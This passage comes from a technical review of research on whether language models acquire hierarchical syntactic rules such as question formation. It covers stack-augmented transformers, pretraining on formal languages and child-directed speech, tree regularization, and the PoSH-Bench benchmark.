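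### Many parses at once

The superposition stack has trouble when the right action depends on words the network hasn't read yet. One example is recognizing strings that consist of a sequence followed by its reverse, such as "0110". A stack can check these strings by pushing the first half and popping during the second, but nothing marks the middle, so the network would have to try every possible midpoint and track each attempt separately.

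In *Stack Attention*, DuSell and Chiang (2023) built a nondeterministic stack into a transformer. The nondeterministic stack simulates a pushdown automaton, a machine with a stack and a small set of internal states. Each item on the stack holds a vector and a symbol from a short list. The machine's next action can depend on its state and the top symbol.

A complete sequence of actions from the start of the sentence is called a run, and each run corresponds to one way of parsing the words so far. A run π has a weight ψ(π), the product of the weights of its actions, and leaves some vector v(π) on top of the stack. For each combination of state q and top symbol x, the network reads

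r(q, x) = [sum of ψ(π) v(π) over runs that end in q with x on top] / [sum of ψ(π) over all runs]

For example, suppose three runs have weights 6, 3 and 1 and leave the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on top. The first and third end with the same state and symbol, and the second ends with a different pair. The network reads one number for each pair, (6 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.59 and (3 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.06. A superposition stack has only one state and one symbol, so it would mix all three runs into a single value, 0.65, and the network couldn't separate the two groups.

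The number of runs grows exponentially with sentence length, but runs share many of their parts. An algorithm that reuses the shared results computes the sums in time proportional to the cube of the length. This is still much slower than ordinary attention, so DuSell and Chiang replaced the attention in only one of their transformer's five layers.

The nondeterministic stack helped on the reversed sequences and on an artificial language designed to be as hard to parse as any context-free language. On the Penn Treebank, it lowered perplexity from the plain transformer's 92.8 to 88.5 with slightly fewer weights, while the superposition stack raised it to 98.7. In a small German-to-English translation experiment, the nondeterministic stack did slightly worse than the plain transformer at all three model sizes. One explanation DuSell and Chiang suggest is that plain transformers of this size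 already learn enough syntax for the task.

### Stacks and ambiguous data

None of those tests used ambiguous training data, so they couldn't show which rule a network learns when the data fit more than one. DuSell and Cotterell, who first posted their study in November 2025, trained networks on ambiguous data for English and German question formation, passives, and a version of tense reinflection in which every verb has a form of "do". They added stacks to transformers, simple RNNs and LSTMs, sized each network to about 200,000 weights, and trained five copies of each with the language-modeling objective. They chose settings and decided when to stop training based on how well a network predicted ordinary, ambiguous sentences, so the generalization set influenced neither choice.

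Only the transformers learned the ordinary sentences of every task. The recurrent networks had to compress the whole input into a fixed-size summary, and DuSell and Cotterell think this kept them from copying the input accurately.

The results for English questions were:

| Transformer | Correct auxiliary first | Whole question correct | Whole question follows linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 65% | 0.5% | 11% |
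| Superposition stack | 33% | 4% | 20% |
| Two superposition stacks | 70% | 16% | 22% |
| Nondeterministic stack | 73% | 32% | 2% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 86% | 19% | 7% |

The 32% is the most striking figure, because earlier networks without supplied trees almost never produced a whole correct question. The Tree-GRU, which was given the trees, scored 69%. The figure can't be compared with results from the studies that trained transformers for a very long time, because DuSell and Cotterell could quote only first-word scores from them.

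The effect on the choice of auxiliary is less clear. The plain transformer already chose the right one 65% of the time. Scores also varied widely between copies, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points for the plain transformer and 15 for the one with a nondeterministic stack. A difference of 8 or 9 points between averages of five copies could easily be due to chance. The stack may have helped more with deleting the auxiliary from its old position and reproducing everything else.

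On the other tasks, the narrower measures gave these scores for the hierarchical rule:

| Task | No stack | Superposition stack | Nondeterministic stack | Two nondeterministic stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German questions | 87% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Tense, with "do" | 15% | 37% | 48% | 17% |
| Passives | 53% | 57% | 61% | 57% |

On tense, even the best network still followed the linear rule 52% of the time. In the original version of the task, without "do", the nondeterministic stack gave no benefit (6%, compared with 9% for the plain transformer). The networks almost never produced a fully correct German question or passive, with or without a stack.

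The stack transformer therefore fails the two-task standard that McCoy and colleagues set for a hierarchical bias. It better supports the narrower claim that a network can learn to form whole questions by the hierarchical rule without parse trees or unusually long training. DuSell and Cotterell themselves say that stacks are not a "silver bullet".

### Why plain transformers score so differently

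The plain transformer in this study did worse than the one Ahuja and colleagues trained, although both had the same training objective. The middle column below gives approximate scores from Murty and colleagues for transformers whose training stopped when accuracy on ordinary sentences leveled off.

| Task | DuSell and Cotterell | Murty and colleagues, early stopping | Ahuja and colleagues, long training |
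|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 65% | 34% | 75% |
| Tense, original version | 9% | 46% | 75% |
| German questions | 87% | – | 95% |
| Passives | 53% | – | 100% |

Length of training is an obvious difference. DuSell and Cotterell checked each network after every 80,000 examples and stopped after three checks without improvement, which would usually end training before a late switch to the hierarchical rule. But length of training can't be the only difference that matters, because the two studies that stopped early also disagree with each other, and the direction of their disagreement reverses between the two tasks.

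The small transformers also had five layers with four attention heads each, while Ahuja and colleagues used six layers with eight heads each. Depth is known to affect which rule a transformer learns. Smaller training choices can matter too. For example, DuSell and Cotterell found that weight decay generally made their networks less hierarchical.

DuSell and Cotterell also changed the scoring. Earlier studies usually took a network's most probable output and marked it right or wrong, whereas they measured the probability the network gives to the right answer. If a network gives the correct auxiliary a probability of 60% in every sentence, it scores 100% by the first method and 60% by the second. If it gives the correct auxiliary 40% and the wrong one 60%, it scores 0% and 40%. The newer method therefore moves the scores of undecided networks towards the middle, which can raise or lower them.

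There are too many differences to tell from the scores whether a stack helps a network more than long training does. A direct test would train transformers with and without stacks for the same long time and score them the same way, which neither study did.

### Practice on formal languages

A designer can also change a network's starting weights instead of its architecture. Ordinary pretraining does this to some extent. On a version of question formation with "have" and "has", DuSell and Cotterell report first-word accuracies of 38% for a plain transformer trained from scratch and 76% for one with two nondeterministic stacks. They quote scores of 59% to 99% for four large pretrained models that Mueller and colleagues tested in 2022. But those models may have seen the crucial kind of question in their pretraining text. Pretraining on artificial languages avoids this problem because they contain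 no English.

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting Structural Hints*, trained transformers first on artificial strings and then on several natural languages. One kind of string had nested pairs, like a Dyck language. In another, the pairs could cross, as in "([)]", a pattern that no context-free grammar can describe in general. Both kinds gave the network practice in linking distant symbols, but crossing pairs prepared it better for natural language. Learning to keep track of distant partners may therefore transfer to natural language more than learning nesting itself.

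In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) measured how much data this practice can save. They proposed that a formal language helps if it has dependencies like those of natural language and a transformer can learn it fully. Shuffle Dyck, for example, meets both conditions. It interleaves several balanced strings of brackets, so each type of bracket balances on its own but different types may cross.

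Their largest model had a billion weights and trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of natural language. When it first trained briefly on a formal language, it reached the same loss with a third fewer tokens in total and did better on grammatical tests. The formal-language training helped more than the same amount of extra natural text. Attention heads that developed during this training remained important for the finished model's scores on syntax.

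These experiments show that training on brackets makes learning from text more efficient. They are weaker evidence about bias in the strict sense, because the natural text still contained sentences that contradict linear rules. Yang and colleagues have since tried Dyck (bracket) training with about as much text as a child encounters.

### Distilling a prior

The languages in those experiments were chosen by hand. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) instead transferred an explicit prior, like the one in the Bayesian comparison of grammars, to a network's starting weights. Their prior covers a large family of formal languages and assigns higher probability to simpler ones.

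The method is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. It repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a language from the prior and generate a few strings from it.
2. Copy the network's current starting weights and train the copy on some of the strings.
3. Test the copy on the other strings.
4. Adjust the starting weights so that a copy trained in this way would have done better on the test.

The training looks for initial weights from which a little further training leads to the right generalization, rather than weights that encode any one language. The prior therefore ends up in the weights as an inductive bias. The resulting LSTM could learn new formal languages from a few examples, as a Bayesian learner can, and could also train on millions of words of English, which is impractical for most Bayesian models. On English, its advantage over an ordinary LSTM was small.

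Putting a bias in a network's starting weights makes its source easier to study, because researchers can change the prior without changing the architecture. Even a flat network can prefer structured languages if its starting weights encode that preference, so the failure of a randomly initialized LSTM on ambiguous data does not show that LSTMs in general would fail.

### Encouraging tree-like representations

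A third approach adds a term to the training loss. Murty and colleagues had found that transformers generalized best when their computation was most tree-like, which raises the question of whether pushing a network in that direction would help. Nandi, Manning and Murty (2024), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, did this with a method called TreeReg:

loss = word-prediction loss + λ × tree penalty

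TreeReg's penalty is low when the network's representation of a phrase is largely independent of the words around it, meaning that the vectors for the phrase and its context are close to perpendicular. An automatic parser identifies the phrases during training, but the finished model needs no parser, as with the tree-planted transformer. TreeReg differs from that method by acting on the network's representations instead of its attention weights.

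Models trained this way on Wikipedia text scored up to 9.5 percentage points higher on tests of syntax and needed less than half as much data to overtake standard models. Their perplexity on unfamiliar kinds of text was up to 10% lower. When used to fine-tune a pretrained Llama model on MNLI, the inference dataset that encourages word-overlap heuristics, the method reduced the accuracy lost on adversarial inference tests by 41.2 points.

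Of the methods that leave the transformer's architecture unchanged, TreeReg encourages phrase structure most directly, but it is also the only one here that uses parse trees of natural language. These trees supply the boundaries of English phrases during training, which a network given a stack or first trained on brackets has to learn without them.

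## Learning from as much language as a child hears

Pretraining on ordinary text can give a flat model a preference for hierarchical rules without any parse trees, but the first models to show this were trained on far more words than a child hears. Estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five range from 6 million to 60 million. Studies that train models on about that much text have produced conflicting results on whether it is enough to create this preference.

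### Networks with and without pretraining

In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) tested four publicly available transformers: T5, BART and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. These networks had been pretrained to restore corrupted passages in large collections of text. The researchers fine-tuned them on ambiguous data for question formation and passives, and trained small networks from scratch on the same data. The table shows how often each network moved the correct auxiliary or noun on the generalization set.

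| Network | Pretrained | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer | no | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | yes | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| BART | yes | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | yes | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| mBART | yes | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

The pretrained networks were also much deeper and larger than the others. To test whether size explained the difference, the researchers replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and trained the networks on the two tasks for up to 500 passes through the data. Their best scores were 40% to 50% on English questions and 25% to 30% on English passives, so the preference came mainly from pretraining. The networks did not consistently follow the linear rule either, perhaps because they had too little data for their size.

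Pretraining text might directly show which rule is correct. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million sentences from mT5's training text for statements next to their corresponding questions. They found 13 such pairs with two auxiliaries, all of which fit the linear rule, and estimated that mT5's training had included about two pairs that did not fit it. But the search left out questions that appear without their statement, the kind Pullum and Scholz counted. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the networks had probably been trained on sentences with the same structure as the test questions. They doubt that the networks relied on this resemblance, because a network has to choose the first word before it writes the rest of the question, and because the networks also produced ungrammatical questions.

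The researchers estimate that mT5 was trained on about 57 billion tokens of English, roughly a thousand times the highest estimate of what a five-year-old has heard. The result shows that a flat model can acquire the preference from text, but not that it can do so from as little language as a child hears.

### Depth and kind of text

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, asked which features of the network and its training text affect generalization. They first compared versions of T5 that were all trained on about 34 billion words of web text. Adding layers improved generalization much more than widening them. For example, a wide network with four encoder and four decoder layers had more weights than a narrow one with twelve of each, but it did no better on questions and significantly worse on passives.

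They then pretrained their own networks on four kinds of text, increasing the amount in steps. One kind came from CHILDES, a public collection of transcribed conversations with children.

| Pretraining text | Amount at which networks moved the correct auxiliary in over half of the test questions |
|---|---|
| Speech to children (CHILDES) | 5 million words |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 100 million |
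| Web pages | 100 million |
| English Wikipedia | 1 billion |

The best network trained on 5 million words of CHILDES moved the correct auxiliary 73% of the time. Mueller and Linzen suggest two reasons why simple language might help. With a small vocabulary, each word recurs in more contexts, which makes it easier to learn which words behave alike. Short sentences are also less ambiguous in structure.

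Training on speech to children along with other text didn't help, although it should have if that speech contained especially useful examples. Adding the 5 million words to 100 million words of Wikipedia changed the score from 27% to 20%, and adding them to 100 million words of web text changed it from 67% to 60%. Mueller and Linzen consider neither change significant. They suggest that the styles may be too different to learn together, and that presenting the simple language first might work better.

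The amounts in the table are rough because the researchers pretrained each network only once. Networks of the same design scored 46% after 10 million words of Wikipedia but 27% after 100 million, which is hard to explain if more text steadily strengthens the preference. The researchers also chose the pretraining length that worked best for CHILDES and used it for the 10-million-word Wikipedia corpus, which may have favored CHILDES in that comparison.

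### A failure on speech to children

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) reported in *How poor is the stimulus?* that networks trained on CHILDES did not learn the hierarchical question rule. They trained ten two-layer LSTMs and ten four-layer transformers to predict the next word in 8.5 million words of adult speech from CHILDES. Both kinds of network predicted new sentences better than a 5-gram model, which counts sequences of up to five words. They also did well on many of the minimal pairs in Zorro, a test based on BLiMP.

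For questions, the researchers offered the networks six versions of each sentence. These are three of the versions for "The dog who has seen a boy did try":

| Question | Auxiliary moved | Auxiliary deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Did the dog who has seen a boy try? | main | main |
| Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? | main | none |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy try? | first | main |

The networks most often gave the highest probability to the last of these. The correct question was their second-rarest choice. Even when the researchers counted both versions that move the main auxiliary and leave the relative clause intact as hierarchical, these made up only 26% of the LSTMs' preferences and 27% of the transformers'.

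The question the networks favor differs from the correct one only in its first word. To reject it, a network has to detect that "has" does not go with "try" at the other end of the sentence. The error may therefore come as much from trouble linking distant words as from a preference for moving the first auxiliary.

In a second experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 real examples in CHILDES. They almost always chose the right first word on ordinary examples, but when the linear and hierarchical rules gave different answers, they followed the linear rule more often. Training first on next-word prediction made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers slightly less so. The choice also depended on which auxiliaries the sentence contained. With some pairs, the networks usually moved the same auxiliary whether it was in the main clause or the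 relative clause, which fits neither rule.

Yedetore and colleagues take this as support for the view that learners need a hierarchical bias. They reason that LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners of patterns in text, so if speech to children contained clear evidence for the rule, these networks would probably have found it. They leave open whether another general-purpose learner could succeed, and whether intonation, meaning or visual information would provide the evidence missing from the words.

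### Why the results differ

The amount of text can't explain the conflicting results, because the networks that failed were trained on more child-directed speech than the ones that succeeded. The difference more likely comes from the examples used to teach question formation. Mueller and Linzen fine-tuned their networks on 100,000 artificial examples. About half were sentences to copy, including the center-embedded statements that largely determined which rule Qin and colleagues' small transformers learned. There were far fewer real examples from CHILDES, and they included no separate statements to copy.

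The two studies therefore measure different things. Mueller and Linzen measured how well pretraining prepares a network to use structural evidence in later examples. Pretraining had a similar effect in MSGS, where it reduced the number of clear examples a model needed. Yedetore and colleagues measured whether a child's input is enough without such examples. But the artificial examples can't fully explain the success in Mueller and Linzen's study, since networks pretrained on Wikipedia saw the same examples and did worse.

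The two studies' networks also differed. Mueller and Linzen's networks trained on CHILDES scored 49% with two layers in the encoder and two in the decoder, and 73% with eight in each. These networks had learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides, whereas Yedetore and colleagues' networks saw only the preceding words. Mueller and Linzen's test questions used only forms of "have", so they could not reveal behavior specific to other auxiliaries.

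So training on 5 million words of speech to children can make a deep network more likely to learn the hierarchical rule later. Neither study shows a flat network learning the rule from that speech alone.

### Four constructions with the direct evidence removed

PoSH-Bench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, covers more constructions and varies the amount of text. It tests four rules that linguists have used to argue that children's input is too poor to learn from:

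| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

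Binding concerns which noun a word like "herself" can refer to. The "wanna" rule allows "Who do you wanna kiss?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", which needs the full form "want to" because "who" is the person laughing.

The researchers built training sets of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three quarters of each of the three smaller sets is transcribed speech, including conversations with children and film subtitles, and the rest is simple written text. They also made versions of these three sets without direct evidence by removing questions with a relative clause on the subject, and sentences in which at least two nouns or pronouns come before a word like "herself". They identified no direct evidence to remove for the other two constructions.

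On each version, they trained three transformers with the GPT-2 design, three LSTMs and a 5-gram model. The test has 500 minimal pairs for each of nine subtypes, such as questions with different kinds of relative clause. Guessing would score 50%.

| Construction | Transformer, 10 million words, filtered | Transformer, 50 million, filtered | Transformer, 100 million, unfiltered | 5-gram, 10 million, filtered | 5-gram, 100 million, unfiltered |
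|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 60.7% | 57.5% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 58.3% | 63.9% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 77.4% | 73.6% |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that the transformers scored significantly above chance on all four constructions after training on only 10 million words, with no direct evidence. They take this as evidence against the claim that such generalizations require inborn knowledge of syntax.

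### What "above chance" shows

The transformer's score of 55.7% on question formation is poor evidence that it learned a hierarchical rule. A 5-gram model scored higher, even though it predicts each word from at most the four preceding words and so can't connect an auxiliary at the front of a question with a verb on the far side of a long subject. The 5-gram model must have used local differences between the sentences, such as "the boy did see" versus "the boy see", and the transformer could have used them too.

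The transformers' scores also fell towards 50% with more text, whereas a model that was gradually learning the rule should improve. The scores fell even though the 100-million-word set contained the crucial questions. The transformers did somewhat better on relative clauses like "who did read the book", scoring 61.5% at 10 million words and 57.7% at 100 million. On the other two types, they scored 50% or slightly below at 100 million words.

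Statistical significance adds little here. Each copy judged 1,500 question pairs, so a score only a few points from 50% is significant. The test also treats the pairs as independent, but the researchers generated them from a handful of templates, so one local cue can affect hundreds of pairs at once.

The other constructions give stronger evidence of learning, but their averages combine very different results. On binding, the transformers trained on 100 million words scored 91% on pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself", where matching the pronoun to the nearest noun also gives the right answer. They scored only 55% on a subtype that includes sentences like "The woman said that the man who met the girl likes himself", where the nearest noun is the wrong one. The models could therefore average 73% while relying a good deal on a linear rule.

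On islands, the transformers scored 94% at 10 million words when the island was a clause beginning with "whether" or a question word. They scored only 37% when it was a relative clause, so they usually preferred the ungrammatical sentence. With 100 million words, the relative-clause score rose to 65%. The 5-gram model scored 77% and 26% on the same two subtypes at 10 million words, so part of this pattern probably comes from the wording of the pairs. The transformers improved with more text and the 5-gram model largely did not, which is better evidence that the transformers had learned something about the constraints.

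Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference. With 10 million words of training data, the transformers scored 55.0% on questions when the data included the crucial sentences and 55.7% when it did not. At their natural frequency, the sentences did not teach these models the rule, which is consistent with Legate and Yang's position in the dispute over how often children hear such questions. But the models had not learned the rule from indirect evidence either, so the experiment does not show that children could learn it without the crucial questions.

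The kind of text mattered in a way that conflicts with Mueller and Linzen's finding. Yang and colleagues write that models learned questions, binding and "wanna" better from their child-oriented text than from Wikipedia. On questions, though, their transformers trained on Wikipedia scored between 59% and 61% at every size, several points higher than those trained on the child-oriented text. Models trained on Wikipedia did much worse on "wanna", a word that rarely appears there.

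### Children and larger models

GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model, scored above 90% on all nine subtypes, including 97% to 99.8% on the three question types. The researchers used it mainly to check that the test was sound. They asked it which of two sentences was grammatical, whereas for the smaller models they compared the sentences' probabilities. The original GPT-2, which has the same design as their larger transformers but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79% on questions by the probability method, so the small models' failure on questions is not a limit of the architecture.

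Yang and colleagues also collected children's scores from earlier experiments:

| Construction | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) |
| Islands: clauses like "after seeing Jack" | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) |
| Islands: relative clauses | 55% (ages 3–4) | 93% (ages 4–5) |
| Binding | 58% (4 years to 4 years 6 months) | 89% (6 years to 6 years 6 months) |

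They warn against comparing these numbers directly with the models' scores. In the experiments, children produced sentences or acted out what they understood, while the models compared two finished sentences. A child asked to produce a question can go wrong in many ways, so a score of 38% does not mean that children do worse than a model that scores 52% by choosing between two options. Many of the errors children make, such as repeating the main auxiliary, also fit the hierarchical rule.

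The change with age is more informative. On questions, children improve by 42 percentage points within a few years, while the transformers did not improve when their training data grew from 10 million to 100 million words. The transformers did improve on binding, but they still scored only 73% after training on more words than a five-year-old has heard. Yang and colleagues conclude that children learn most of these constructions from less input than the transformers need.

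### Three added biases

If children learn faster because of a bias, adding a similar one to a model might narrow the gap. The researchers tried three biases with the 10-million-word set. The first came from a round of training on strings of brackets from a Dyck language. The second came from tree-planting, which uses parse trees to steer attention during training. The third was a preference for recent words.

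The third comes from the idea that young children's limited memory helps them learn by keeping their attention on nearby words. Attention normally gives each earlier word a score and converts the scores into weights. The researchers subtracted a penalty from each score:

penalty = 0.6ᵗ × distance

where t is the number of the current pass through the data and distance is how many positions back the word is. For a word ten positions back, the penalty is 6 when t is 1, which multiplies its influence relative to the current word by about 0.002. When t is 9, the penalty is 0.1 and the factor is 0.9, so the restriction has nearly disappeared.

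On three broad tests of grammar, including BLiMP, tree-planting gave the best results and the recency preference came second. On PoSH-Bench the differences were smaller and less consistent. Tree-planting helped with questions and binding but not with islands, even though islands involve links across phrases. Combining bracket practice with the recency preference did help with islands.

No single bias helped with everything. But the researchers tested only one version of each bias, with fixed settings, and other versions or settings might change the differences on PoSH-Bench.

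### What the indirect evidence consists of

Outside PoSH-Bench, experiments have often found that models can learn a pattern after the direct evidence for it is removed from their training text. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Models trained on a modest amount of text learned the pattern even when the text contained no examples of it, partly from related constructions. The same year, Patil and colleagues filtered out direct evidence for 15 of BLiMP's grammatical patterns from Wikipedia text, one pattern at a time, and accuracy usually fell only modestly.

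These experiments show that indirect evidence exists, but the second does not identify it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for it among 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They trained five copies of a transformer with 67 million weights and estimated how much each sentence contributed to its success on each pattern. Their method, called an influence function, approximates what would happen if one sentence were missing:

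change in error on the minimal pairs ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ describes how the loss on sentence i changes with the model's weights, and q describes the same for the error on the minimal pairs. H describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. The value is high when learning to predict the sentence also moves the weights in a direction that reduces the error on the pairs.

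For each pattern, the researchers set aside the direct evidence and took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained. To test the influence estimates, they removed these sentences and retrained the models from scratch. For all 15 patterns and in all five models, this reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that mattered for one pattern had little effect on accuracy for most others.

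Many of the influential sentences had part of the structure being tested. One pattern requires a model to choose "themselves" over "itself" in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves." One influential sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," which has the pronoun and its subject but no relative clause. Where the researchers could measure such partial matches, the influential sentences had a median of 4.7 times as much of the relevant structure as random sentences. They shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than random sentences did.

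For the five patterns with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the same number of indirect ones. But Dai and colleagues chose the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random, so the comparison doesn't show that indirect evidence is better. The largest losses also tended to occur on patterns the models had barely learned, so those losses may reflect fragile surface cues. For instance, the models chose correctly in only 31% of the pairs testing questions.

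Models do not always generalize easily from related sentences to a new construction. Dai and colleagues note that *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) found only weak generalization of this kind. The filtered experiments on BLiMP also used Wikipedia, so they do not show how much indirect evidence speech to children contains.

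### Evidence from another language

A model that has acquired a general preference for hierarchical rules should be able to use it in a new language. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by training models first on one language and then on their filtered English Wikipedia text. The filter removes kinds of sentences that provide evidence for hierarchy, and these made up half of the first-language sentences in one condition and none in the other. Each model made eight passes through 50 million tokens of each language. During the English stage, the researchers froze the transformer's layers, so it could learn new word representations but had to process them as before.

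The table shows accuracy on English agreement in CLAMS.

| First language | Without evidence for hierarchy | With evidence | Gain | Gain with no shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | 5.5 points | 0.8 points |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | 0.5 points | −0.3 points |

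The gains from other languages were small, and the models stayed close to chance. In the statistical analysis, German had a clear effect on CLAMS but Japanese did not. On the natural sentences of MultiBLiMP, evidence in German lowered the score by 2.5 points, but that test has far fewer items, so the change could be noise.

For the last column, the researchers gave every English token a new identity, so that none matched a token from the first stage. This nearly eliminated the gain even when both languages were English and so had exactly the same grammar. With 1,000 shared tokens, the gain from English returned to 5.8 points. The frozen layers had evidently not stored a rule that the model could apply to any new set of words. Perhaps those layers rely on singular and plural words having particular representations, and ambiguous English text alone does little to make the model rebuild them.

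Larger multilingual models can transfer grammatical knowledge between languages under easier conditions. Mueller and colleagues trained mT5 to form questions in English but only to copy sentences in German. When tested on German questions, the model almost always put the correct auxiliary at the front, though it rarely deleted the original. But mT5 had already been trained on large amounts of text in both languages, including German sentences with evidence for hierarchy, whereas the models in the newer experiment could get that evidence only from their first language.
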